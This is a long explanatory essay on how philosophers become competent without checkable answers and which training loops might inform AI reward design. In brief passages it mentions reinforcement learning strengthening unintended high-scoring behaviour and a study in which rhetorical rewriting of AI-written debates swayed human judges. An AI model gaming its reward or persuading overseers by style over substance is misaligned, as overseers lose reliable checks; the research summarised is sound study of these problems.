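# How philosophers become competent without ground truth, and which of their methods could train AI systems

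## Learning a skill when no one can check the answers

Philosophers study questions such as what knowledge is, what makes an action wrong and how minds relate to bodies. They train through a first degree, usually a doctorate, and then years of writing papers that colleagues criticize. Universities employ the people who complete this training as experts, yet almost none of them find out whether an answer was right. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan worked, and a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a philosopher can defend a theory of knowledge for thirty years without any event that shows whether it is correct.

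How philosophers acquire a skill when no one can check their answers, if they do, is a question for psychology and for the part of philosophy that studies its own methods. It now also matters in practice to AI developers, whose most dependable training methods are for fields where a machine can check the answers. Many of them want systems that reason well in other fields too.

### Ground truth and feedback

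Ground truth is a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the judgement under test. For example, a patient's heart fails or keeps beating regardless of what the nurse thought. Feedback is information about how a performance went, and a feedback loop is a cycle in which a person or machine produces work, receives a verdict on it, adjusts, and produces more. A loop can run without ground truth, as when a student revises an essay until the teacher likes it. Ground truth can also exist without reaching the learner, as when a parole board does not hear what became of the prisoners it released.

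Good feedback requires the learner to meet many cases, get a clear and prompt result on each, and be able to work out, perhaps without putting it into words, why some attempts succeed and others fail. *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019), by Theodore Bach, a philosopher at Bowling Green State University, gives the example of a chess player who is checkmated right after every queen sacrifice, and so has direct evidence that the sacrifice is a poor strategy.

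### Which experts outperform novices

Psychologists who compared experts with novices in many occupations found that experts do consistently better in chess, livestock judging and meteorology, but generally no better in clinical psychiatry, long-term political forecasting and stock brokerage. For a while psychologists disagreed about expertise, because those who studied chess masters came to admire experts, while those who studied clinicians came to distrust experts.

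Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were on opposite sides of that divide. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed likely to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remembered a strong sense of knowing how each candidate would do in combat, which persisted even though the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were close to worthless. He had also read the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about twenty studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. When Kahneman and Klein began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009)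 together, they expected to disagree on many issues, but they found that they mostly agreed.

They argue that quick judgements become reliable when the surroundings contain regular cues to the right answer and the person has had enough chances to learn them. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases identified a range of signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because if public information could predict how a stock will do, the price would already reflect it.

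Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) sorted occupations by how well their experts perform. The good performers include livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians and chess masters. The poor ones include stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they do some of their tasks well and others badly. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. Philosophers are on neither list. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to the task. He thought psychologists had disagreed about experts because some had studied people who judge human behaviour, while others had studied people who work on static problems, such as those of physics. The features he found in the favourable tasks include predictable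 outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback.

Philosophers have mostly taken up feedback from that list, but it is only part of the explanation. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' long-term political forecasts over many years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task's unpredictability. The twentieth century would have gone very differently if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and no forecaster could have known how. Prompter feedback would not have helped the experts much. Larrick and Feiler argue more generally in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

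If true philosophical theories have reliable signs, and learners lack only feedback on their attempts to spot them, then a better training scheme would produce better philosophers. If humans can't detect any such signs, no training scheme will do so, however good its feedback. Nobody has shown which is the case, and the answer may well vary from one philosophical question to another.

### Kind and wicked environments

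The standard terms for good and bad feedback come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) defines a kind learning environment as one where people receive accurate and timely feedback, which makes their quick responses accurate. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong. His best-known example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions were always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

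Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. They call the environment kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. Suppose a personnel manager hires only candidates who score above 10 on some test, and so never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the firm also gives its recruits excellent mentors, the recruits do well because of the mentoring, but their success increases the manager's faith in the test. More hiring may not correct the error, since the new cases are biased in the same way.

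A philosophy student wants to learn to judge whether a theory is true, but her feedback is how teachers and colleagues receive her arguments. Her learning environment is kind to the extent that their approval matches the truth. The psychologists' method can't measure that match, because that would require an independent list of true theories.

In a 2013 passage that Bach quotes, the philosopher Steve Clarke compared philosophers with a nurse who has an intuition (a judgement that comes without conscious reasoning) that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The nurse can ask other nurses whether they share the intuition and, more importantly, will find out from what happens to the patient whether it was right. Philosophers often ask each other about their intuitions, but they have no such outcome to observe: "We cannot directly discover what knowledge really is or what morality really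 demands." Clarke concluded that professional philosophers' intuitions are probably not accurate, which Bach disputes.

### Recognising a success

Even many verdicts are useless to a learner who cannot tell success from failure. Bach calls the need to tell them apart the success-identification requirement. A chess player who thought being checkmated meant winning would not improve, however many games he played. A teacher may recognize success for a pupil who cannot, but then we have to explain how the teacher learned to recognize it. The learner or the teacher also has to be right about what counts as success, and general agreement in the profession does not settle that, since astrology also has institutions that confer standing on its practitioners.

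Chess and mathematics meet the requirement easily. Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher Bach draws on, says that these fields have a clear "quality parameter": players win or lose, and a proof is valid or it isn't. Bach stresses that the fields where experts do badly usually meet the requirement too. A political forecaster who predicts unending peace knows that a third world war would prove her wrong. A doctor who diagnosed heartburn and learns ten years later that the patient was in cardiac arrest knows that the diagnosis was wrong. Experts in these fields do badly because they learn of their mistakes late or never, though they know what a mistake would look like.

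Philosophers seem to have a different problem. Physicalists hold that the mind is wholly physical, and dualists deny it. Each side tends to think the existing considerations are enough to settle the matter. Physicalists point to the history of science, in which one thing after another has turned out to have a physical explanation. Dualists point to beings we can apparently imagine that are physically just like us but have no experience. The two sides disagree about which of these considerations count and how much, and neither is waiting for an event that would undermine the other's view.

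Bach gives a neater example in a companion paper, *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*. Psychological egoism is the theory that people only ever act, ultimately, for their own benefit. Its defenders and opponents agree that people sometimes jump on grenades to save others, but they explain it differently. Since both sides expect the same number of soldiers to jump, counting soldiers won't help anyone choose between them.

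Some philosophical claims can be checked. Logicians have formal proofs, and researchers can compare some theories about how words refer to things with how people use the words. Bach uses the term "armchair domain" for any field whose questions can't be settled by the available evidence or the rules of a formal system. He includes most of philosophy, theoretical physics and parts of cognitive science, and treats membership as a matter of degree.

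### Procedural and content expertise

Philosophical training has checkable answers in one area, the field's methods. Bach distinguishes procedural expertise, which is skill with these methods, from content expertise, which is reliability in reaching correct answers to the field's questions. Procedural expertise includes seeing whether a conclusion follows, drawing a distinction where an argument needs one, and knowing what earlier philosophers said on a question. Bach thinks trained philosophers plainly have more of it than novices, because success is a matter of following rules and teachers constantly correct mistakes.

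A student might argue that nobody can rule out that they are dreaming, so nobody knows anything about the world around them. The teacher points out that the conclusion follows only if knowing something requires ruling out every way of being wrong. The student adds that as a premise, which makes the argument valid. The teacher could show anyone that the original argument had a gap, but philosophers have long disputed whether the new premise is true, and on that the teacher can offer only an opinion and some reasons. The feedback has helped the student a great deal with constructing a valid argument but very little with judging whether its conclusion is true.

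Bach warns that good feedback on procedure can teach a skill that doesn't achieve its purpose. A quack doctor can give pupils clear, immediate corrections on how to apply snake oil, and they will become very good at applying it without helping their patients. If philosophy's rules of method are sound, skill in using them should help people towards true theories, but it isn't enough, since philosophers of roughly equal skill arrive at opposite positions. So feedback that teaches method well may do little to make people's conclusions more accurate. This is easy to miss, because a person who argues skilfully for a false theory looks much like one who argues skilfully for a true one.

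### Reward signals and checkable fields

AI developers face the same problem when they have to score a model's answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing. Developers then commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because this cycle repeats so many times, each score has to take little time and money to produce. It also has to be right, or nearly so, because the algorithm strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behavior the developers never meant to reward.

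Work in mathematics and programming can be checked quickly and fairly reliably. Software can compare a final answer with the known one, check a formal proof line by line, or run code against a set of tests. These checks can miss errors, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and faulty code can pass weak tests, but they don't depend on whether anybody finds the work impressive. An essay on whether knowledge requires certainty has no answer key. Developers can pay people to rate such essays, or train a second model to predict the ratings. The reward then depends on what raters approve of, so a persuasive bad argument may be rewarded as highly as a good one. Developers could instead reward only procedure, such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and not score whether the premises are true.

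### The five loops of philosophical training

Philosophers have long trained with few answer keys, learning mostly through five feedback loops. A supervisor reads a student's drafts over several years, says what is wrong with them, and gives the student a working example to copy. In a seminar, the audience raises objections to a paper, and the speaker has to answer them or concede. Someone finds a counterexample, a case in which a general claim seems to give the wrong result, and the claim's defender must revise the claim, dispute the verdict on the case, or give the claim up. Referees, the specialists who assess papers submitted to a journal, recommend for or against publication and often say what to change. Over a career, philosophers learn what the profession values because colleagues cite, invite and hire the people whose work they think well of.

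## Apprenticeship: supervised reading, writing and imitation

Philosophy students spend most of their training reading and writing under teachers who do both better than they do. The sequence varies by country and department, but students usually start with set texts and short papers, revise their work in response to comments, and finish with a dissertation that a committee examines. The people who judge their work at each stage were trained in much the same way.

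### From the set text to the defence

Philosophical training starts with reading. A class may spend a week on a few pages of Descartes while the teacher points out which sentence is the conclusion, which ones support it, and where Descartes is stating an objection he means to answer. The student then writes out the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, and the teacher checks the list against the text. Outside formal logic, this is the closest philosophical training comes to an answer key. Scholars dispute what Descartes meant in some passages, but a student who credits him with the view he is attacking is plainly wrong.

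Short papers are harder to grade. In a typical assignment, the student explains an argument, raises one objection to it, and says how its defender should reply, all in about a thousand words. The instructor grades for accuracy, clarity and whether the objection bears on a premise the argument needs. The grade mostly doesn't depend on whether the student's conclusion is true, and many teachers give high marks to papers whose conclusions they reject. At Oxford and Cambridge, students also have tutorials almost every week of term, where one to three of them discuss an essay with a tutor. The tutor can ask what a sentence means, and students write far more essays than in most courses, with prompt feedback on each.

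Comments on particular lines can show a student where her argument went wrong, which a grade can't. Suppose she writes that lying is wrong because it uses the listener for the liar's own ends, and concludes that it is wrong to lie to a friend about her surprise party. From a B alone, she can't tell which of forty sentences went wrong. If the teacher writes "whose ends does the party serve?" beside the word "uses", she knows where to look. She can limit the claim to lies that serve the liar, or argue that the friend is being used anyway. The teacher can then tell from the next draft whether the student understood the note or just deleted the sentence. Many undergraduate courses have no next draft, so the student never learns whether the repair would have worked.

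Doctoral students in the United States usually take courses for about two years before a qualifying examination. Depending on the department, they sit written exams on a long reading list, submit a portfolio or defend a single long paper. Faculty use the examination to judge whether a student can handle the main positions without help. They may give little more than a pass or a fail, so the examination selects students more than it teaches them.

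The dissertation takes several more years. The student writes chapters and gets the most useful criticism from the supervisor's comments on successive drafts. The finished work must make an original contribution that specialists would have to take seriously. At the defence a committee questions the candidate, often for an hour or two. British universities normally bring in an examiner from another university and keep the supervisor off the panel. Few candidates fail outright, largely because supervisors hold back work that they expect to fail.

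### Where the supervisor's standard comes from

A supervisor who writes "this objection isn't serious" is applying a standard she probably couldn't state in full. She learned it from her own supervisor, from papers she admired, and from how colleagues received her work. Her student sees hundreds of such verdicts and begins to anticipate them. Skills that people have but can't put into rules are called tacit, and close supervision is a good way to pass them on.

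The neonatal nurses' skill was also tacit, but blood tests eventually showed whether they were right. No comparable test exists for a supervisor's verdicts. A student who learns to predict them may be learning to recognise weak objections or may be learning the supervisor's dislikes, and the supervisor would approve either way. A pupil who copied every step of the examination by Hogarth's typhoid doctor, without washing his hands, would have matched the doctor's perfect record by infecting patients too.

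Whole schools can pass on errors like this. After the Second World War, many philosophers at Oxford approached problems by asking what people would ordinarily say. Some argued that it is a mistake to say that a postbox in plain view and good light looks red to you, because people say "looks" only when there is some doubt. Paul Grice, who was also teaching at Oxford then, replied that the remark would be odd because it is too weak to be worth making, but still true. Most philosophers now accept his distinction between what is false and what is merely misleading to say. Students who had learned to treat oddness as a sign of falsehood had received consistent feedback on a faulty method.

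The case also counts in favour of apprenticeship, since Grice had learned his close attention to words in the same setting and used it to find the fault. A school passes on its methods along with its mistakes, and a good pupil can use those methods to find the mistakes. Committees, outside examiners and moves between departments also help, because they expose a student to people with other habits, but they help much less with an assumption that the whole profession shares.

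### What studying philosophy does to reasoning

American philosophy majors score well on the GRE and the LSAT, the admission tests for graduate school and law school, and departments advertise this. The scores alone are weak evidence that the training improves reasoning, because people who already reason well may be more likely to choose philosophy.

Some of the difference exists beforehand. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), tested 157 students during the first week of an introductory course at the University of North Carolina. The questions had tempting wrong answers. For example, one asked what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race, and the answer is second, not first. The students gave more correct answers than every comparison group of American adults, including people with graduate degrees,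 and the course can't have caused this because it had barely begun.

*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007), a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, combined 52 studies that tested students' critical thinking at the start and end of a course. Students in ordinary philosophy courses gained 0.26 standard deviations per semester (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). Students in other subjects, with no special teaching in critical thinking, gained 0.12. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, at 0.12 to 0.39 for philosophy and 0.075 to 0.17 for the other subjects, and Álvarez Ortiz concluded that the difference might be due to chance.

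Conventional courses in critical thinking itself did better, with gains of 0.34 to 0.40 whether or not philosophers taught them. Gains were 0.68 and 0.78 in courses that used argument mapping, where students draw diagrams of which claims support which. Her supervisor, Tim van Gelder, had developed argument-mapping software, so results from other groups matter. Prinzing and Vazquez's 2024 review describes two such studies. In one, Simon Cullen and colleagues compared students in a mapping course with students who had wanted a place but not got one. The mapping students improved much more on logic puzzles, and independent judges rated their final papers higher. In the other study, weak students seemed to benefit, but strong students got worse over the semester.

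Students who improve over one semester may also be no further ahead by graduation than they would have been otherwise. Huber and Kuncel (2015), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, found that students' critical thinking generally improves substantially over a normal college education, and that trying to teach it across a whole curriculum doesn't necessarily add to the long-term gain.

*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) provides the best evidence that philosophy itself helps. It used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors, taken at the start of their first year and the end of their last. Philosophy clearly attracted students who already had strong verbal skills. A student one standard deviation above average on the verbal part of the SAT, the main college entrance test,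 had 57 per cent greater odds of majoring in it.

They then compared final-year results while adjusting for where the students had started. For the admission tests they adjusted for SAT scores, and for two questionnaires on curiosity, open-mindedness and similar habits they adjusted for first-year answers to the same questions. These are the adjusted results:

| Measure | Philosophy majors compared with others | Philosophy's rank among majors |
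|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 573 against 540, or 0.48 standard deviations higher | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 against 155, or 0.35 higher | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind (self-rated) | 0.24 higher | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views (self-rated) | 0.21 higher | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors had no advantage in mathematics. This supports a real effect of training, because students who were simply cleverer than their SAT scores suggested would probably have done better in mathematics too. Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy majors take the GRE and LSAT, and found no sign that SAT scores were more strongly linked to taking the tests among philosophy majors than among other students.

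Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning, so some philosophy majors may have arrived with a talent for the LSAT that the adjustment missed. The majors' average would also rise if students who found they were bad at philosophy switched to another major. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest comparing majors with minors, who take fewer philosophy courses, to see whether taking more courses has a larger effect.

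If the effect is real, it is on procedural expertise, since the LSAT's questions concern what follows from a passage. The study doesn't show which part of the training helps, since every major reads set texts, writes papers and gets comments. It also doesn't cover doctoral training. In the 2024 review's reanalysis of an earlier survey, people with philosophy doctorates did no better on tests of logic and reflection than people with other doctorates or medical or law degrees, but both groups scored close to the maximum, so the tests could hardly have shown a difference.

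### The skill that nobody practises

Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, points to a gap in the curriculum. Many philosophers treat intuitions about cases as evidence. In one famous case, the last survivor of the world's collapse painlessly destroys every remaining animal and plant. Readers are expected to judge this wrong even though no other human is left to be harmed, and that judgement counts against any theory that permits the act.

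Philosophy students practise writing essays, formulating arguments and testing whether they are valid. Andow observes that they never work through lists of cases just to get better at judging them, the way musicians practise scales or mathematics students solve equations. They meet cases only when discussing a theory. He finds this especially strange because feedback on intuitions is rarely quick, clear and wholly reliable, so philosophers should need more practice than people in other fields.

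One reply is that philosophers get enough practice with intuitions informally, just as they learn to ask good questions at talks by asking a lot of them. Andow answers that if intuitions are a main source of evidence, a well-designed programme would hardly leave improving them to chance. Another reply is that philosophers need only modest skill with intuitions. Andow agrees that they needn't train like Olympic swimmers, but says this doesn't explain why they don't train at all. He thinks the omission makes sense only if practice would bring no significant gain or the time is better spent elsewhere.

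The most likely explanation is that nobody could write the workbook's answer key. A violinist can hear a wrong note, but a student working through fifty cases could check her answers only against the majority verdict of philosophers. Drilling would make her quicker and more like the majority, whether or not the majority is right. This explanation is a problem for anyone who thinks experience makes philosophers' intuitions reliable, because students who meet cases informally have no answer key either. Andow is less sceptical. He thinks philosophers get some indirect corroboration of their intuitions, and he expects experience to improve those intuitions somewhat, though less than it improves a meteorologist's forecasts. Experiments on professional philosophers bear on whether he is right.

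An AI developer could run Andow's drill overnight on thousands of cases, each paired with the verdict most philosophers give. The resulting model would predict philosophers' verdicts. It would help identify unusual judgements but give no independent reason to trust the usual ones.

### Finished papers, missing drafts

Language models first encounter philosophy in published books, articles and web pages, somewhat like a student reading a library without a teacher. Training on good papers gives a model the vocabulary, the standard positions and the shape of a competent argument. But readers of a published paper rarely see the objections that defeated earlier versions, the supervisor's comments or the rewriting. Drafts with comments are mostly in private files and email, so few of them can reach a model.

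A collection that matched each draft with its comments and the revised version would fill part of this gap. It would contain bad arguments by intelligent people, with the fault marked and a repair attempted. Students and teachers would have to consent, and somebody would have to judge whether each revision improved the paper, since authors sometimes make a paper worse to please a commentator.

Developers also train models on demonstrations. They pay skilled people to write good answers to sample requests, and adjust the model so that it produces similar ones. This is the nearest counterpart to the supervisor's worked example. Engineers who built early self-driving vehicles found that skilled demonstrations may not show how to recover from a mistake. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. A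 good driver stays in the lane, so the demonstrations alone would not have shown the network how to return after drifting out of it. Pomerleau altered the camera images to look as though the van had strayed, and paired them with the steering that would correct it.

Expert essays used as demonstrations of good philosophy seldom show the author starting from a confused premise, noticing the confusion and recovering. An AI model will sometimes write a confused premise, and if it has been trained only on clean essays, it may continue fluently from there. Marked and corrected drafts would supply examples of such recoveries.

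### Writing the expert's standard down

A developer could also ask experts for the standard itself and have a machine apply it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this for news reporting in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They work with Forum AI, a company that develops such evaluations, and wanted an automated judge of whether AI systems cite good sources and treat political questions neutrally.

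The team first showed AI-written answers to senior practitioners and asked what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict. A small group turned the interviews into written standards with rating scales, and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently. More experts then labelled a set of answers, with a senior expert settling disagreements, and the team adjusted a language-model judge until it reproduced the labels.

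Two experts who hadn't helped to write the standards agreed well when they sorted sources into six types, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They scored 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral. On which way it leaned politically they scored 0.65, just below the team's minimum of 0.67. On examples held back from its development, the automated judge scored 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality against the experts' settled labels, using a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect.

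Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents devise scoring guides without expert labels. The expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts beyond chance was 0.79 on which sources were problematic, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' systems. Some of this advantage was to be expected, because all three systems were scored against the experts' verdicts and only the expert-guided judge had the experts' standards. Even that judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' when the task was to rank whole answers by the quality of their sources.

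So people can write down a good part of what a panel looks for, and a machine can apply it. This doesn't show that the panel is right, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might have set different targets. They defend their reliance on experts partly by citing Kahneman and Klein, and they name intelligence analysis among the fields that arguably offer regular patterns and feedback, although Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

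A panel of philosophers could probably agree on some items for a scoring guide, such as whether an essay states the opposing view in a form its defenders would accept, or whether a key word changes meaning halfway through. But physicalists and dualists would disagree about an item such as "the premises are plausible". When Forum AI's experts have this kind of disagreement, a larger group reviews the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. In philosophy, a model trained on those labels would earn more reward for defending the view with the most supporters on the panel. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to label some cases as contested in future, which would suit philosophy better.

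### Whether a copy can do better than the original

A model that learns from several experts can be more accurate than any of them. If three experts each misjudge 20 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong in only about 10 per cent. A model that copies a single expert can also be more accurate than that expert. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that formulas fitted to clinicians' own judgements usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did, because a formula, unlike a tired clinician, weighs the same evidence the same way every time. A model that imitates a supervisor's comments could likewise be more consistent than the supervisor.

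Mistakes cancel out like this only when they vary from expert to expert. If all three experts learned from the same teacher to dismiss a good objection, the majority will dismiss it too. A model trained on their verdicts will reproduce the error more consistently than they did, and so will any model trained on its scores.

Systems that clearly surpassed their human examples had a source of correction besides those examples. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong players' moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself, where each game had a winner. Forum AI's team had no such result to aim at. They stop adjusting a judge when it agrees with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other, or when its agreement with them stops improving. A philosophy model could get some independent correction from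 software that checks whether conclusions follow, but only for arguments that someone has translated into formal logic. For other arguments, it would need critics who look for faults in the argument, whether or not it resembles the work of a good philosopher.

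## Seminar critique: objections and replies

Philosophers find such critics in seminars, where the speaker usually talks for less than an hour and then answers objections for about as long. Most questioners can follow up at least once if the answer misses their point. Students exchange objections and replies less formally in classes, reading groups and arguments over lunch.

### Claim, objection, reply

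Suppose a speaker argues that if the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything we do, nobody deserves punishment. People deserve punishment only if they could have acted differently, she says, and in such a world nobody could have. A listener objects that "could have acted differently" changes meaning between the two premises. We excuse a man for not helping when his hands were tied, because he would have failed even if he had chosen to help. Most wrongdoers have no such excuse, even if the past and the laws of nature fix what they do. The laws rule out only acting differently after exactly the same past.

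The speaker can withdraw the argument, deny that the meaning changes, or argue that deserving punishment requires the more demanding ability. The last reply adds a premise to her paper, and someone will probably object to that next.

A speaker learns from seminar critique whether her argument survives an attack by informed people looking for faults. Objectors give their reasons, so everyone in the room can check the objection, which they can't do when a supervisor just writes "not serious" in a margin. The objector also learns, often within a minute, when the reply shows that she misread a premise. A student who attends one seminar a week in term might hear two or three hundred objections a year, most with replies. Few other parts of the training offer so many cases with such quick responses.

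Surviving a seminar is still weak evidence that an argument's conclusion is true, since the participants may not have known enough to see the flaw. A failed argument may also have a true conclusion.

Seminars also change what people find obvious. The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff, in a blog post on his book *Forming Impressions*, says that much of philosophy is philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, by drawing distinctions and proposing analogies. A reader replied that people can make the same starting judgements consistent in many incompatible ways, with no outside check to choose between them. Chudnoff answered that it may be enough to know something general, such as that drawing distinctions often helps, even if that knowledge relies on intuition. His answer seems fair for the distinction between tied hands and a fixed past, which people can accept whatever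 they think about punishment, but it is less reassuring when a seminar has talked its members into a contested verdict.

### Why an argument is easier to judge than its conclusion

Listeners who disagree about free will can agree that the first version of a speaker's argument had a gap. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds on this observation. It defines a question as conceptual if it has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments.

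Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Hardly anyone expects philosophers to settle soon whether it is true. But suppose Alice proposes the theory, and Bob objects that our judgements about some cases seem to depend on more than consequences, and that the theory gives trouble when total wellbeing is infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The first is more central, while the second is harder to argue with. If Alice had proposed the theory only for finite worlds, the second would be nearly irrelevant. People can agree on all this without agreeing about utilitarianism.

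Judging an objection differs from judging a theory partly in how much the judge has to take into account. To judge an objection, she needs one position, one objection and some background. To judge utilitarianism, she needs every consideration that bears on it, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a view of how much each should count. Physicalists and dualists, for example, disagree about how much each consideration in their debate should count.

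The advantage disappears when an objection just denies a contested claim. If a position rests on God's existence and the critic argues only that God doesn't exist, anyone who rates the objection has to judge whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues also found that arguments presenting a case and inviting a reaction tend to seem stronger to people who already accept the conclusion.

### How the cycle fails

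Objectors can't challenge an assumption they all share. In 1970 Peter Singer had lunch with Richard Keshen, a fellow graduate student at Oxford, who turned down the spaghetti because the sauce had meat in it. Singer asked why, and the conversation led to his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). Moral philosophers at Oxford had been criticizing each other's arguments carefully, but few had asked whether an animal's suffering counts less than a person's. The question deserved discussion whoever is right about eating meat, but Singer took it up only after meeting someone who didn't eat it.

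Deference has a similar effect. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, though the right one was easy to see. A student in a seminar can't check her objection just by looking, and she may reasonably suspect that the famous speaker has already thought of it. She usually has more to lose by being wrong in public than by keeping quiet.

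Seminars also favour people who talk well. Someone who needs a day to find the right reply looks, during the seminar, as if they have none. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation matters when the evidence stays the same. They had AI models write debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, heavier with jargon, built around an early claim, or reliant on a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study couldn't show an effect for any of the four styles on its own. The researchers had also kept only rewrites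 that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

Some flaws go unnoticed for years. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Although mathematics has clear rules about proof, other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. A philosopher whose argument has a similarly hidden gap may defend it for a whole career, and each seminar that misses the gap will make the argument look stronger.

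### A rubric for critiques

Cooper and colleagues tried to turn judgements about objections into data by collecting 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques and people wrote the rest. The texts cover topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory (the study of rational choice), AI safety and politics. The team adapted many of them from books, magazines and blogs, and took others from students' coursework. They deliberately included some critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed.

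Six people gave 1,458 ratings in all, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text. They didn't see who or what had written each critique, although the style often gave away an AI model. They scored seven things from 0 to 1:

| Score | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How far the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
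| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength times centrality |

Strength times centrality estimates how much of the position the critique destroys. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, that either would make Z true, and so that Z is 75 per cent likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50 per cent, so an attack on X has a centrality of one third. If the critique only justifies halving one's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5, and the product is one sixth.

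The rubric also has rules against some common faults of seminars. Pointing out that most philosophers reject the position doesn't make a critique stronger. Raters have to imagine meeting the critique for the first time, so it isn't marked down for being familiar. If the position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading that the critique handles worst, so a critic can't score well by attacking only the silliest interpretation.

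### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One example in the dataset concerns a claim usually credited to David Hume, that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from purely factual premises. The position text offers an apparent exception, an argument with the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual, since the first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

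One critique replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise does contain the word, but it only reports a belief. A person who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality, since it attacks something the argument needs, but they rated its strength 0, 0 and 0.10 and gave it overall scores no higher than 0.05.

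Another critique is that the "ought" is already in the second premise. The claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true includes the claim that if she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to. Nobody could establish the premise without first settling what Bertie ought to do. All three raters gave this critique a strength of 1, with overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an AI model Anthropic released in 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. It wrote that the first premise smuggles in moral content through Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. They found that models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes when shown worked examples.

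### What the raters agreed on

To test how much the ratings depend on the rater, the team randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only because of an argument, never just because others disagreed.

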